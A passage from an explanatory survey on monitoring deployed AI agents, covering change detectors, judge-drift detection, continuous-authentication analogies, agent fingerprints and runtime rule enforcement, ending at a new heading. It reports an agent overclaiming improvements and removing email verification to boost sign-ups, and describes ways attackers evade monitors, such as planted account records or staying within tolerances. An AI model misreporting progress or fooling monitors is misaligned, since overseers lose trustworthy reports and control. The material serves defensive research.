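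Another approach is to design the signal and the bet together. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to watch a coding agent for combinations of simple events, such as a repeated action together with a failed tool call. Each time a learned combination occurs, the evidence for stopping the run grows. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming tasks, the monitor saved 34 percent of the tokens but stopped 13.6 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. The share of finished runs that were correct rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent.

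The reported percentages fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 3 of 22 successful runs and 29 of 98 failed ones, so it missed about 70 percent of the failures. With so few successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 3 and 35 percent.

### When the judge changes

A verifier is often a commercial model that its supplier can update without notice. If the verifier's scores suddenly fall, the agent may have got worse or the verifier may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart when a strong language-model judge scores a stream of finished outputs. The method is meant to detect changes that happen between runs.

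The method uses a fixed set of examples, called anchors, that people have already scored. Li's main setup has 200 anchors, and the judge rescores a randomly chosen one after every fifth output. The anchors and their human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the human ones. One e-process monitors this gap and another monitors the quality of new outputs. If the anchor alarm comes first, or soon enough after the quality alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the system.

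Li tested this on ratings of assistant responses and of summaries. Each condition had 60 streams of 1,200 outputs each, with any change coming after the first 300 outputs. The table compares three ways of monitoring the anchors after a real update from one Gemini model to another, which made the judge slightly more lenient. The first figure in each cell is for responses and the second is for summaries. Alarms before the update do not count as detections.

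| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Updates detected | Median delay in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary z-test, repeated after every anchor | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Page-Hinkley, a classical detector related to CUSUM | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |

Li describes the z-test, which compares recent scores with the baseline at the 5 percent level, as standard industry practice. It appears to be three or four times as fast as the e-process, but its alarms are almost useless because it raises one on most streams where nothing has changed. The e-process was designed to raise false alarms on fewer than 10 percent of such streams, and it did so without separate calibration streams. It sets the size of each bet from earlier results, so it risks little while the gap stays the same and could still detect a change that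 came after 300 outputs.

The cause was harder to identify when Li gave the judge stricter instructions, because the monitor of new outputs then raised alarms as well. When the method allowed the anchor alarm to follow the other alarm by up to 300 outputs, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of responses and in all 120 streams of summaries. Half of these streams also contained a real decline in the system, which the method, by design, does not report separately until someone has checked the judge.

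The number of anchors matters a great deal. In a test with an artificial change in the judge, Li used only 50 anchors and scored one after every twentieth output. The method wrongly attributed the judge's change to the system in 48 of 60 streams of responses. An operator could have rolled back a healthy agent as a result.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Checking whether outputs are correct often takes a person, so the number of labels limits how closely an operator can monitor an agent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to reduce the need for labels. At each time step, the monitor receives 1 example with a true label and 15 without. The second model labels all 16, and the true label helps correct its errors. The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence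 that the average error rate since the start has risen too far above the normal rate.

In one test, a language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. Its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels, so the 15 extra examples per step shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450. The delay is long partly because the monitor averages over the whole stream, including the 200 good steps at the start. The default limit on false alarms was loose, at 25 percent over the whole stream.

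*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no labels for correct or incorrect outputs. It starts with a small set of normal examples, 30 in the experiments. As new data arrive, the monitor estimates when a change might have occurred, trains a classifier to tell older data from newer data, and bets that the next example will look like the newer data. One version uses a language model to suggest in plain words what has changed.

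The monitor can keep revising its hypothesis about what has changed because it places each bet before receiving the next example. In a test with restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52 to 88 percent. The version with a language model learned to check for mentions of atmosphere and detected the change only slightly more slowly than a monitor that was given the change in advance. It was faster than a monitor with a fixed description of the right topic, because that monitor's few sample texts about atmosphere did not accurately reflect how the reviews had changed.

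The delays of the two methods are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Zhang and colleagues process 16 examples per time step. An alarm from Zhang and colleagues' monitor is evidence that the error rate has risen, while an alarm from Zhou and colleagues' monitor is evidence only that the data have changed, possibly for the better. When Zhou and colleagues tested their monitor on clinical notes drafted by AI, it detected a model update after which many doctors reported better structure and less unnecessary text.

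The false-alarm guarantees differ too. Zhang and colleagues limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream. Zhou and colleagues control the average run length to false alarm, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm occurs. Their proof applies only as the set of normal examples becomes very large, though 30 examples were enough in their simulations.

### What the guarantees assume about calibration data

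All these methods need data that accurately represent healthy behaviour. E-valuator requires the successful runs used for calibration and later successful runs to be independent draws from the same distribution. Schirmer et al. and *Learn then Bet* make the slightly weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs carries no information, so a new run must look as if it could have been one of the calibration runs.

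Zhang and colleagues make no assumptions about how the data change later or how good the second model is, but their calibration examples must be independent samples of normal conditions. Zhou and colleagues also assume that healthy observations in the stream are independent of each other, but successive steps of one agent run rarely are. Li's method allows dependence, but the human scores on the anchors must remain a valid standard. If people's idea of a good answer changes, someone has to score the anchors again.

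Xie considers exchangeability difficult to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into later prompts, and suppliers update models. After such a change, including a switch to a new model, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and recalibrate.

The length of the calibration runs also matters. If the shop calibrated E-valuator on 20-step rehearsals, the threshold would be based on the highest of only 20 ratios in each run. A healthy migration of 1,000 steps has many more chances to exceed it. Ville's inequality would prevent this problem for an exact e-process, because it holds for runs of any length, but that guarantee does not extend to estimated ratios.

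Even with perfect calibration data, a 5 percent limit on false alarms applies only to successful runs as a group. If one migration in ten involves an unusual database, false alarms could interrupt half of those migrations and no others, and the overall rate would still be 5 percent. The shop could calibrate a separate threshold for such databases, but at α = δ = 5 percent it would need at least 59 successful migrations of that kind.

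## What continuous authentication of human users has shown

Like a one-time evaluation of an AI agent, a login checks a user only once, and anyone who later picks up the unlocked device has the same access. Continuous authentication keeps checking the user's identity for the rest of the session. It mostly relies on behavioural biometrics, which are measurable habits such as typing rhythm, touch gestures, movement and choice of apps, although some systems use the camera to recognise the user's face. Researchers published early results on typing in 1995.

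### From enrolment to lockout

The system first has to learn what the legitimate user is like, a stage known as enrolment. A typing monitor records how long the user holds down each key and how much time passes between one key and the next. The stored profile contains the mean and standard deviation of each of these times. Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Free-text Authentication via Instance-based Keystroke Dynamics*, describe a common way of comparing new typing with the profile, the scaled Manhattan distance:

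distance = average of |observed time − usual time| / standard deviation

Suppose a user takes an average of 120 milliseconds to get from T to H, with a standard deviation of 20. A gap of 180 milliseconds is three standard deviations above that average. One such gap is only weak evidence that someone else is typing, so the system averages over many keys and pairs of keys.

A trust score combines the evidence over time. Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, tested one for faces. The user enrols by turning their head in front of the camera, which provides 50 reference images. After a normal login, the trust score starts at 1. Once a second, the system compares the camera image with the reference images, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1, and updates the score:

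new trust = 0.978 × old trust + 0.022 × similarity

If no face is visible, the system multiplies the old score by 0.983 instead. The device locks when the score falls below 0.5, and the user then needs a PIN, password or fingerprint to unlock it. Starting from a score of 1, the device locks after 38 seconds if it sees a stranger with a steady similarity of 0.12, and after 42 seconds if it sees no face. A user who looks away for ten seconds loses only 15 percent of the score and can regain it after looking back.

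*Continuous User Authentication Featuring Keystroke Dynamics Based on Robust Recurrent Confidence Model* (Kiyani, Lasebae and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar score to typing. The score rises or falls after every keystroke but never goes above 1, so a long period of normal typing cannot build up credit for an intruder to use. CUSUM's reset to zero has the same purpose. Once the score drops below an alert level, which is set above the lockout threshold, each suspicious keystroke lowers it by more than usual.

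### What the equal error rate leaves out

Every threshold produces two error rates: the share of impostor samples that the system accepts and the share of genuine samples that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. The equal error rate is the value of both at the threshold where they match. It is convenient for comparing methods, but it describes a single decision about a fixed amount of data. It doesn't measure how much an intruder can do before that decision, or how often a legitimate user has to log in again over a working day.

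*Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018), a study of 736 people, therefore recommends measuring the time needed to identify an impostor who has started typing. Bours and Mondal (2015), in *Performance evaluation of continuous authentication systems*, instead proposed counting actions. The average number of impostor actions is how many an intruder performs before lockout, and the average number of genuine actions is how many the legitimate user performs before a false lockout. They also pointed out that most supposedly continuous systems are periodic, because they wait for a whole block of actions before each decision. For such systems, *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) gives two simple formulas, where *N* is the number of actions in a block:

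average impostor actions = *N* / (1 − false acceptance rate)

average genuine actions = *N* / false rejection rate

Ayotte and colleagues measured equal error rates on the everyday typing of 103 people, using blocks of 100 and 200 digraphs (pairs of successive keystrokes). The last two columns below contain values calculated from their results with the formulas.

| Digraphs per decision | Equal error rate | Average impostor actions | Average genuine actions |
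|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7% | 111 | 1,031 |
| 200 | 7.8% | 217 | 2,564 |

The longer block has the better equal error rate, but it lets an intruder type about twice as much. This matters because a phishing email takes only about 120 characters, according to an estimate cited by Ayotte and colleagues. Earlier methods needed blocks of 500 characters or more. However, the shorter block locks out the legitimate user two and a half times as often. The formulas assume that decisions are independent and that the intruder starts at the beginning of a block. An intruder who takes over halfway through can be harder to detect because the first half of the block is the legitimate user's typing.

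Average impostor actions correspond closely to the detection delay of a change detector, and average genuine actions to its average run length to false alarm. Both are needed to judge a system. Kiyani and colleagues tested two versions of theirs on the typing of 75 people, in sequences of 512 keystrokes. The first version never locked out a genuine user in the main test, and impostors typed an average of about 118 keystrokes before lockout. The second locked impostors out after an average of about 46 keystrokes, but it falsely locked out 90 percent of the users at least once. Kiyani and colleagues preferred the second version because it was faster, but many employers would probably choose the first.

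In that test, the system had trained on typing from the people who later acted as impostors. When it had not trained on the impostors' typing, the averages rose to about 145 and 66 keystrokes.

A record of no false lockouts is also convincing only if the test was long. By the rule of three, a user who types 512 keystrokes without a false lockout could still be falsely locked out about once every 170 keystrokes on average.

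### Results from 2015 to 2020

Early systems were slow to detect intruders, compared with how quickly an intruder who knows what to look for can act. *Context independent continuous authentication using behavioural biometrics* (2015) used recordings of 53 people's typing and mouse movements during normal computer use. In the best result, the system never locked out 47 of these people, and it detected impostors using their accounts after an average of 275 actions, a figure that excludes the other six people.

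Mahbub, Komulainen and colleagues (*Continuous Authentication of Smartphones Based on Application Usage*, 2018) modelled which apps a person uses at different times of day, on weekdays and at weekends. To simulate an intrusion, they followed 200 observations from one person's phone with 200 from another's, spaced 30 seconds apart. They reported detecting the intruder within about 2.5 minutes, but that is when the average score across all users fell below a chosen threshold. They did not report how often legitimate users also fell below it. The equal error rate was about 32 percent on the same data and still 16 percent on a larger, more varied set of phones. With error rates like these, a system that made a decision every 30 seconds would keep interrupting the phone's owner. Mahbub and colleagues therefore suggested using app usage to supplement other signals.

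Families and hospital teams often share devices, so a change of user is not always an intrusion. *Quickest Intruder Detection for Multiple User Active Authentication* (Perera, Fierrez and Patel, 2020) applies change-detection theory to phones with one to seven legitimate users. For each new face image, the system calculates one likelihood ratio per enrolled user, comparing a stranger with that user, and adds the logarithm of the smallest ratio to a running score. The score rises only if the face fits a stranger better than it fits any enrolled user.

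The tests used two sets of face images from phones, one from three recording sessions and the other from two months of everyday use. The table shows the average delay, measured in number of images, when the probability of a false alarm before the intrusion was 2 percent.

| Method | Recording sessions, 1 user / 7 users | Everyday use, 1 user / 7 users |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 2.3 / 4.5 | 72.9 / 118.1 |
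| Change detector | 1.6 / 2.5 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| Change detector that skips images | 2.3 / 2.5 | 4.3 / 10.2 |

With one image every three seconds, the change detector took about 17 seconds to detect an intruder on a single user's phone in everyday use. Using only the latest image took more than three and a half minutes. In the recording sessions, the advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared for a single user when Perera and colleagues allowed 5 percent false alarms. A single score was then informative enough, as in the tests on mathematics problems.

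The version in the last row skips images while its score is low. In the recording sessions, it used only about 30 percent of the images before the intrusion, often with little extra delay. If each check of an agent required a call to an expensive model, the operator could reduce the number of calls in the same way, but skipping steps is safe only for problems that persist.

### Missing evidence and ageing profiles

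Palmetshofer and colleagues tested their face-based trust score on 25 people, first in a controlled setting and then during everyday phone use. They simulated intrusions by joining a recording of one person to a recording of another, with three seconds of black images in between. The system locked out every intruder. In the controlled setting, it falsely locked out the user in only 2 of 150 recordings, both on laptops in low light. It performed worse in everyday use, as the table shows. The table's last column is calculated by assuming that false lockouts occur at a steady rate.

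| Lockout threshold | Five-minute recordings with a false lockout | Average time to lock out an intruder | Average use before a false lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 of 121 | 9 seconds | about 20 minutes |
| 0.4 | 10 of 121 | 20 seconds | about 1 hour |

An extra 11 seconds of delay reduces false lockouts to about a third. Even so, few people would want to enter their PIN every hour because the phone had misidentified them.

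The system detected intruders faster in poor conditions. On laptops, it took 22 seconds in good light and 10 in low light. Low light had already reduced the legitimate user's trust score, so the intruder started closer to the threshold. A short delay can therefore be a sign that the system gives everyone low trust scores, including legitimate users.

In 21 of the 27 recordings with a false lockout at the higher threshold, the face was partly or completely out of view at some point, for example because the user was eating or holding the phone at an angle. A decaying trust score treats missing evidence similarly to evidence of an intruder, although the two are different. *VIGIL* (Fonseca, Atreya and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem of telling a persistent attacker from a genuine user with a weak signal. The proposed system can accept the user, reject the user or run further rounds of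 verification when the evidence is inconclusive, the same three options as in Wald's sequential test. It also shortens the verification window as the process continues, which limits how long an attacker's result can stay inconclusive.

Profiles also become outdated. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks. They measured how well four recognition methods worked as the gap between enrolment and use grew. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6 to 27.2 percent with no gap and from 25.5 to 37.1 percent with a seven-week gap. The most accurate method at the start was still the most accurate at the end, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its initial accuracy and dealing with ageing through regular re-enrolment.

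But a change in behaviour does not always make a person harder to recognise. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 133 people who typed the same phrase over 110 days. Two thirds changed their typing speed significantly, yet the equal error rate of a simple distance method stayed near 18.5 percent over 90 days. The two studies used different phrases and enrolment procedures, so an operator would have to measure how quickly profiles become outdated in a particular system.

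A system can also update the profile automatically as the user's behaviour changes. Dibya and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by changing their behaviour slowly until the profile fits them. Their safeguard penalises updates that move the profile too far from a fixed reference.

### What carries over to agents

The trade-off between delay and false alarms applies directly to agents, but the delays measured for people probably underestimate those for agents. Researchers who join two recordings know exactly when the intrusion starts, whereas someone has to judge when an agent's run began to go wrong. They also have plenty of examples of intruders, because any other person can serve as one. Perera and colleagues estimated what an intruder's scores look like from the faces of 11 other people. Examples of failed migrations are much scarcer, and migrations can fail in very different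 ways. On the other hand, these simulated intruders did not try to imitate the legitimate user, so a determined human attacker might take longer to detect.

The work on shared phones suggests that the shop's monitor could keep a separate baseline for each phase of the agent's work. The agent behaves differently when it studies the old tables, converts records and cleans up, so a monitor with a single baseline could raise a false alarm at each new phase. With one baseline per phase, the monitor would raise an alarm only if the agent's steps fit none of them. But a deletion that would be normal during the clean-up would then also look normal at step 600, so the monitor would also need a record of which phase the agent is supposed to be in.

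Some systems that monitor human users already analyze logs, a kind of record that agents also produce. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues, 2026) uses Android system logs to detect unusual network identities, battery timing and Wi-Fi surroundings. The false-positive rate stayed below 1 percent in tests that included harmless Wi-Fi changes. The researchers inserted the anomalies themselves, so the tests do not show how well the method detects unfamiliar problems.

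Agents' profiles go out of date as people's do, but they are easier to replace. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) describes a conflict between the stable profile that authentication requires and the changing behaviour of users. People change gradually and dislike enrolling again, whereas an agent often changes abruptly after an update, and the shop can repeat its rehearsals overnight to record a new baseline. Updating the baseline automatically is as risky for agents as it is for people. If the shop added every apparently successful migration to the baseline, a slow decline in the agent's performance would come to look normal. The shop should keep a fixed set of verified runs for comparison, much as Li's method keeps its human-scored anchors.

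False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for human users. A legitimate user can end a false lockout in a few seconds with a PIN, and this second check is usually much more reliable than the monitor. In the system of Dibya and colleagues, for example, suspicious typing sends the user back to a password check with an equal error rate of 3.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the monitor. At one of its settings, the monitor rejects 16.5 percent of genuine samples. If every rejection triggered the password check, a legitimate user would have to enter the password about every six samples, which would be irritating but harmless. The shop has no similarly quick way to prove that a migration is healthy, so after each alarm someone has to pause the agent and inspect its work, which can take hours.

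The biggest difference is that authentication checks who is acting, while the shop needs to know whether the work is right. A login system lets the legitimate user do whatever the account allows, so it offers little protection against a dishonest employee using their own account. With the price error, the approved agent is still running on the approved model with its own credentials, so even a perfect identity check would pass at every step. Conversely, if the supplier replaced the agent with another that did the job equally well, an identity monitor would raise an alarm although nothing was wrong with the migration.

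### Behavioural fingerprints of agents

Identity does matter when someone might secretly replace an approved agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for this case with four parts: a record of the model and its configuration, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic key, and proof of which person owns the agent and what they have authorised it to do.

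The behavioural fingerprint contains measurements such as response time, refusal rate and, for a trading agent, the average size of its trades. In one example, an agent is documented as responding within 200 milliseconds, but its 95th-percentile response time over 30 days is 220 milliseconds. The model may have been replaced, but an overloaded server or ordinary drift could also explain the mismatch.

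A fingerprint like this cannot distinguish copies of an agent. Two people type differently even if they have the same job, but two agents with the same model, prompt and tools behave alike. Ramil and colleagues recognise that many agents can share the same model, and rely on the cryptographic key to identify each one. The key identifies the agent but not its model, because an agent can keep its key after someone replaces the model.

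They also prove that the system will detect such a replacement if at least one monitored measurement moves further from its baseline than the permitted tolerance. The proof is simple because it assumes the most important part, that the replacement visibly changes the agent's behaviour. Ramil and colleagues also show that an attacker who keeps every measurement within its tolerance escapes detection. They describe the assumption as empirical and suggest monitoring more measurements and setting the tolerances statistically, for example with CUSUM. They report no experiments testing how often real replacements would exceed the tolerances.

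Detection could also be slow. Suppose a replacement model doubles the refusal rate from 3 to 6 percent. With a detector set to one false alarm per 1,000 requests, the classical formula gives a detection delay of about 570 requests. The formula tends to overestimate the delay, but an attacker would probably still have time for hundreds of transactions. Response times might reveal the replacement sooner, but they might not change at all if the attacker chose a model of similar size.

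AgentAssay compared working styles and found some experimental evidence that behaviour can reveal that an agent has changed. But it used sets of completed test runs, so it offers little evidence of how soon a monitor could detect a replacement during a run.

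## Checking each action against written rules

Statistical monitors and identity checks need a record of normal behaviour to compare with. A rule such as "no change to production before approval" can be checked without one, by looking at whether the approval came first. Runtime verification, in its formal sense, means checking a running system against rules like this one, which describe permitted sequences of events. The same action, such as switching the shop to its new tables, breaks the rule before approval but is allowed afterwards.

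### A small machine for the approval rule

Developers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms like "always", "eventually" and "earlier" to ordinary logic. The approval rule becomes:

always (production change → approval at some earlier step)

Software translates this formula into a finite-state machine, which reads one event at a time and stores only its current state. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy it and violated if every continuation would violate it, and both of these verdicts are final. Otherwise, the rule is undecided.

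The machine for the approval rule has three states and starts in the first:

| State | Verdict | After an approval | After a production change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | undecided | move to Approved | move to Violated |
| Approved | satisfied | stay | stay |
| Violated | violated | stay | stay |

All other events leave the state unchanged. Suppose the migration agent asks for approval but doesn't wait for the answer:

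| Event | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the old tables | undecided |
| 2 | The agent tests its script on a copy | undecided |
| 3 | The agent asks for approval | undecided |
| 4 | The agent switches the shop to the new tables | violated |
| 5 | The manager approves | violated |
| 6 | The agent deletes the old tables | violated |

The approval at event 5 comes too late. If the manager had approved before the switch, the verdict would have become "satisfied" and stayed that way, whatever the agent did next. This is a weakness of the rule, because an approval meant only for the switch would also cover deleting the old tables.

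*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which every irreversible action on an object needs an earlier approval for that same object. The paper's logic can also set time limits. Under a 24-hour limit, a data export passes if the consent is 12 hours old and fails if it is 48 hours old.

### Rules that a finite run can settle

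A monitor has only the part of the run that has already happened, which is enough to settle some rules but not others.

| Rule | Can a monitor confirm it during the run? | Can it detect a violation during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| No table is deleted without an approval for that table | no | yes |
| The agent eventually removes its temporary tables | yes | no |
| The agent removes its temporary tables by step 1,000 | yes | yes |
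| Every customer request eventually gets an answer | no | no |

The rule against deleting a table without approval stays undecided while the agent complies, because the agent could still break it later. The rule requiring cleanup stays undecided until the agent cleans up, because it could still do so. A deadline for the cleanup would settle whether the agent broke the second rule, as would the end of the run.

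The last rule is undecidable for a service that never stops, because an unanswered request may still get an answer and new requests keep arriving. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example of a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

Some requirements need a more expressive language than simple temporal logic. It can require an alarm within a certain number of steps, but it cannot limit the false-alarm rate over a rolling window because it cannot calculate rates (*SoK*, 2026).

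### Blocking an action or reporting it

The same machine can serve as a monitor or as a commit check. The detection delay at event 4 is zero steps either way. However, a monitor would report the switch only after customers had started using the new tables, while a commit check would block it.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent reads. Their rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks, only at that call in 18 percent, and never in 30 percent. A monitor of finished steps could therefore have stopped about half of the attacks, and a commit check about 70 percent, assuming that blocked agents found no other way to complete them. The median early alarm came one call before the final harmful call, so the monitor would have had to halt the agent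 automatically.

Blocking actions doesn't help when the agent fails to do something it should. If the agent forgets to delete its temporary tables, the shop needs either a monitor with a deadline or a check that runs when the agent tries to finish. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built an end-of-run check into a system called Agent-C, which treats the end of a run as a separate event.

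Agent-C checks each tool call before the call runs. If the call would break a rule, the model has to choose again. The rules can refer to data held by the tools as well as to earlier calls. For example, an agent may open an order only after looking up the customer, and only if the order database shows that the order belongs to that customer.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can also depend on what may have influenced an action. For example, FORGE can block an email to an outsider if the agent has read both a confidential file and an untrusted document. Its guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. If the migration agent could also reach the database through a script that FORGE did not intercept, the rules would not stop actions taken through that script.

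The table compares agents with and without these systems. Agent-C's figures for completed tasks count only those completed within the rules.

| Test | Safety measure | Without / with | Tasks completed, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compliance with the rules | 77.4% / 100% | 71.8% / 75.2% |
| Agent-C, customer service, GPT-5 | Compliance with the rules | 83.7% / 100% | 66.1% / 70.6% |
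| FORGE, AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 14.1% / 0.9% | 83.7% / 62.5% |

Agent-C's compliance is perfect because it is designed never to pass on a call that breaks a written rule. FORGE stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. When a commit check blocks a legitimate action, that is equivalent to a false alarm. With rules for airline customer service, however, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. FORGE tells the agent why it blocked an action, so the agent can correct its mistake.

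The checks themselves are fast. In the customer-service tests, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, and the median task took less than 7 percent longer. In a small test of rules about confidential files, runs took 35 to 104 percent longer, partly because the agent made more model calls after an action was blocked.

### What a precise rule still depends on

Checking actions against a written rule doesn't require calibrating an alarm threshold, and random variation between healthy steps cannot trigger a violation. The check can still be wrong if the rule or the record of events is flawed, or if software misreads free text.

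*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tests rules that combine a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user before a transfer to anyone outside the family. Rules written by people stopped more than 90 percent of a coding agent's unsafe runs. Each check took about 3 milliseconds, in runs that averaged 25 seconds. Rules written by a language model caught 87 percent of the risky code. Some of these rules recognised only the sensitive files named in the model's examples. A rule for a household robot was too broad, banning all pouring, even to water a plant.

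A good rule can also fail because the record is incomplete. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules that required approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. The rules flagged 70 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29 percent of 123 harmless runs. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, because the user in this benchmark sends one message at the start and cannot respond to proposals. The rules therefore raised an alarm at every risky action. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 2.4, so it is weaker evidence than a single error in the migration example.

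This is more a problem with the benchmark than with the method. Users can reply in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and they gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs.

Records can be misleading as well as incomplete. In one recorded attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then made a harmful deletion. The monitor counted the first call as an approval and raised no alarm, even though a call by the agent is poor evidence that a person agreed.

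Kekatos and colleagues also tried a narrower rule for bank transfers, which flagged only payments to accounts that had not appeared in earlier account data. This reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 out of 25 harmless runs, but it also reduced detection of attacks from 79 to 70 percent. An attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which removed the flag from 94 percent of the flagged runs. The researchers fixed this by accepting account details only if they came from a lookup the agent had made. The fix did not reduce detection, but an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still deceive the monitor.

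Another safeguard is to compare the log with the changes observed. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) requires every observed change to match a logged, approved action, and every such log entry to match an observed change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison found every planted fault and raised no false alarms. The faults were of the four kinds it was designed to catch, including unlogged changes and log entries for changes that never happened. The comparison does not detect wrong content written to the right place, such as the price error.

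### Four data-protection rules

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, measured what happens when a monitor has to interpret free text. Their system, C-Trace, enforces four principles from the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law:

- The agent needs consent before it processes personal data, unless another legal basis applies.
- It may use the data only for declared purposes.
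- It may use only the data necessary for that purpose.
- After a person asks for their data to be erased, it may not disclose that person's details.

C-Trace turns each message and tool call into an event, and a program called an extractor labels the personal data in it. C-Trace then checks the event against the four rules and can block it. If a user writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," C-Trace still blocks the marketing email, because it accepts consent only from the application's own opt-in records.

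The four case studies were an online shop, an airline, a medical-records assistant and a bank checking new customers. Each had 100 harmless dialogues and 400 in which a user tried to make the agent break a rule. The agent used GPT-4o mini, and the researchers set it up not to refuse requests so that they could measure what the monitor could do alone. Without a monitor, the agent broke the rule in 1,033 of the 1,600 attempts.

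With exact labels, C-Trace blocked all of these violations and none of the harmless dialogues. Kahani and colleagues then randomly removed correct labels to measure missed violations and, in a separate test, randomly added wrong labels to measure false alarms. The table gives the worst result across the case studies and, for missed violations, across the four rules.

| Error rate in the labels | Violations missed | Harmless dialogues flagged |
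|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | up to 12% | up to 16% |
| 25% | up to 33% | up to 24% |
| 50% | up to 60% | up to 54% |

The rule about declared purposes missed nothing at any error rate, because it does not use these labels. Checking the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, so a more accurate extractor would probably be worth some extra time. The simulated errors were independent, whereas a real extractor might miss the same kind of address every time.

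The perfect score with exact labels shows that the rules work as written, but lawyers could still disagree with them. Kahani and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of the violations using the text of the law. Its judgments matched the study's classification in 88 percent of cases overall, but only 71 percent of those about consent.

The comparison with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in single messages, shows why the history of a dialogue matters. Presidio stopped many attempts to collect unnecessary data but let through nearly all the consent violations, because a marketing email looks the same with or without consent.

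### Checking the result instead of the agent's claim

An operator might also want a rule that the agent may keep a change only if it improved the result. Someone or something then has to judge whether it did. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared three ways of making that judgment. The agent in the study edited a website to increase sign-ups, making six changes per run. A simulation that the agent could not access calculated the number of sign-ups from the finished site.

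The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56 percent of them. The table shows averages over three runs per method, each starting from about 33 sign-ups.

| Basis for keeping a change | Kept changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model's reading of the files and changes | 44% | 100 | 87 |
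| The simulated sign-ups | 0% | 113 | 113 |

The zero in the last row follows from the method, which kept only changes that raised sign-ups. The stronger model accepted 40 percent of the changes that did not help and rejected 38 percent of the real improvements. It could judge whether a change looked sensible, but nothing in the files showed how visitors would react. The same model made no mistakes on a second task, where the requirements were written down and could be checked in the files. A judge therefore needs outside data only when the files don't contain the information that determines success.

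The outside measurement was also misleading, because it counted the rise in sign-ups as progress when the agent removed the email verification step. The stronger model had objected to such a change because it would add unverified accounts, and a real business might well agree. The experiment was also small, and its simulated visitors responded to only four features of the site, so the differences may not be the same size on real websites.

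For the migration, the shop should check the database itself, as Khurdi did to find damage, and choose carefully what to compare. Counting the converted records would not reveal the price error, because no records are missing. A commit check that compared each batch's order totals with the old tables would block the first bad batch at step 400, without a statistical detector, but it would not catch a batch with correct prices and wrong delivery addresses.

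## How well monitors detect failures in live agent runs

The check that compares order totals catches the price error only because someone thought to write it. A running monitor might also catch failures that nobody has written a check for. Dubey tested this with monitors that learn only from healthy runs. The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, including 770 runs in which live agents used real tools. In the main tests, Dubey caused the failures deliberately, for example by corrupting a tool's results, so the step where each failure began is known.

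### From telemetry to an alarm

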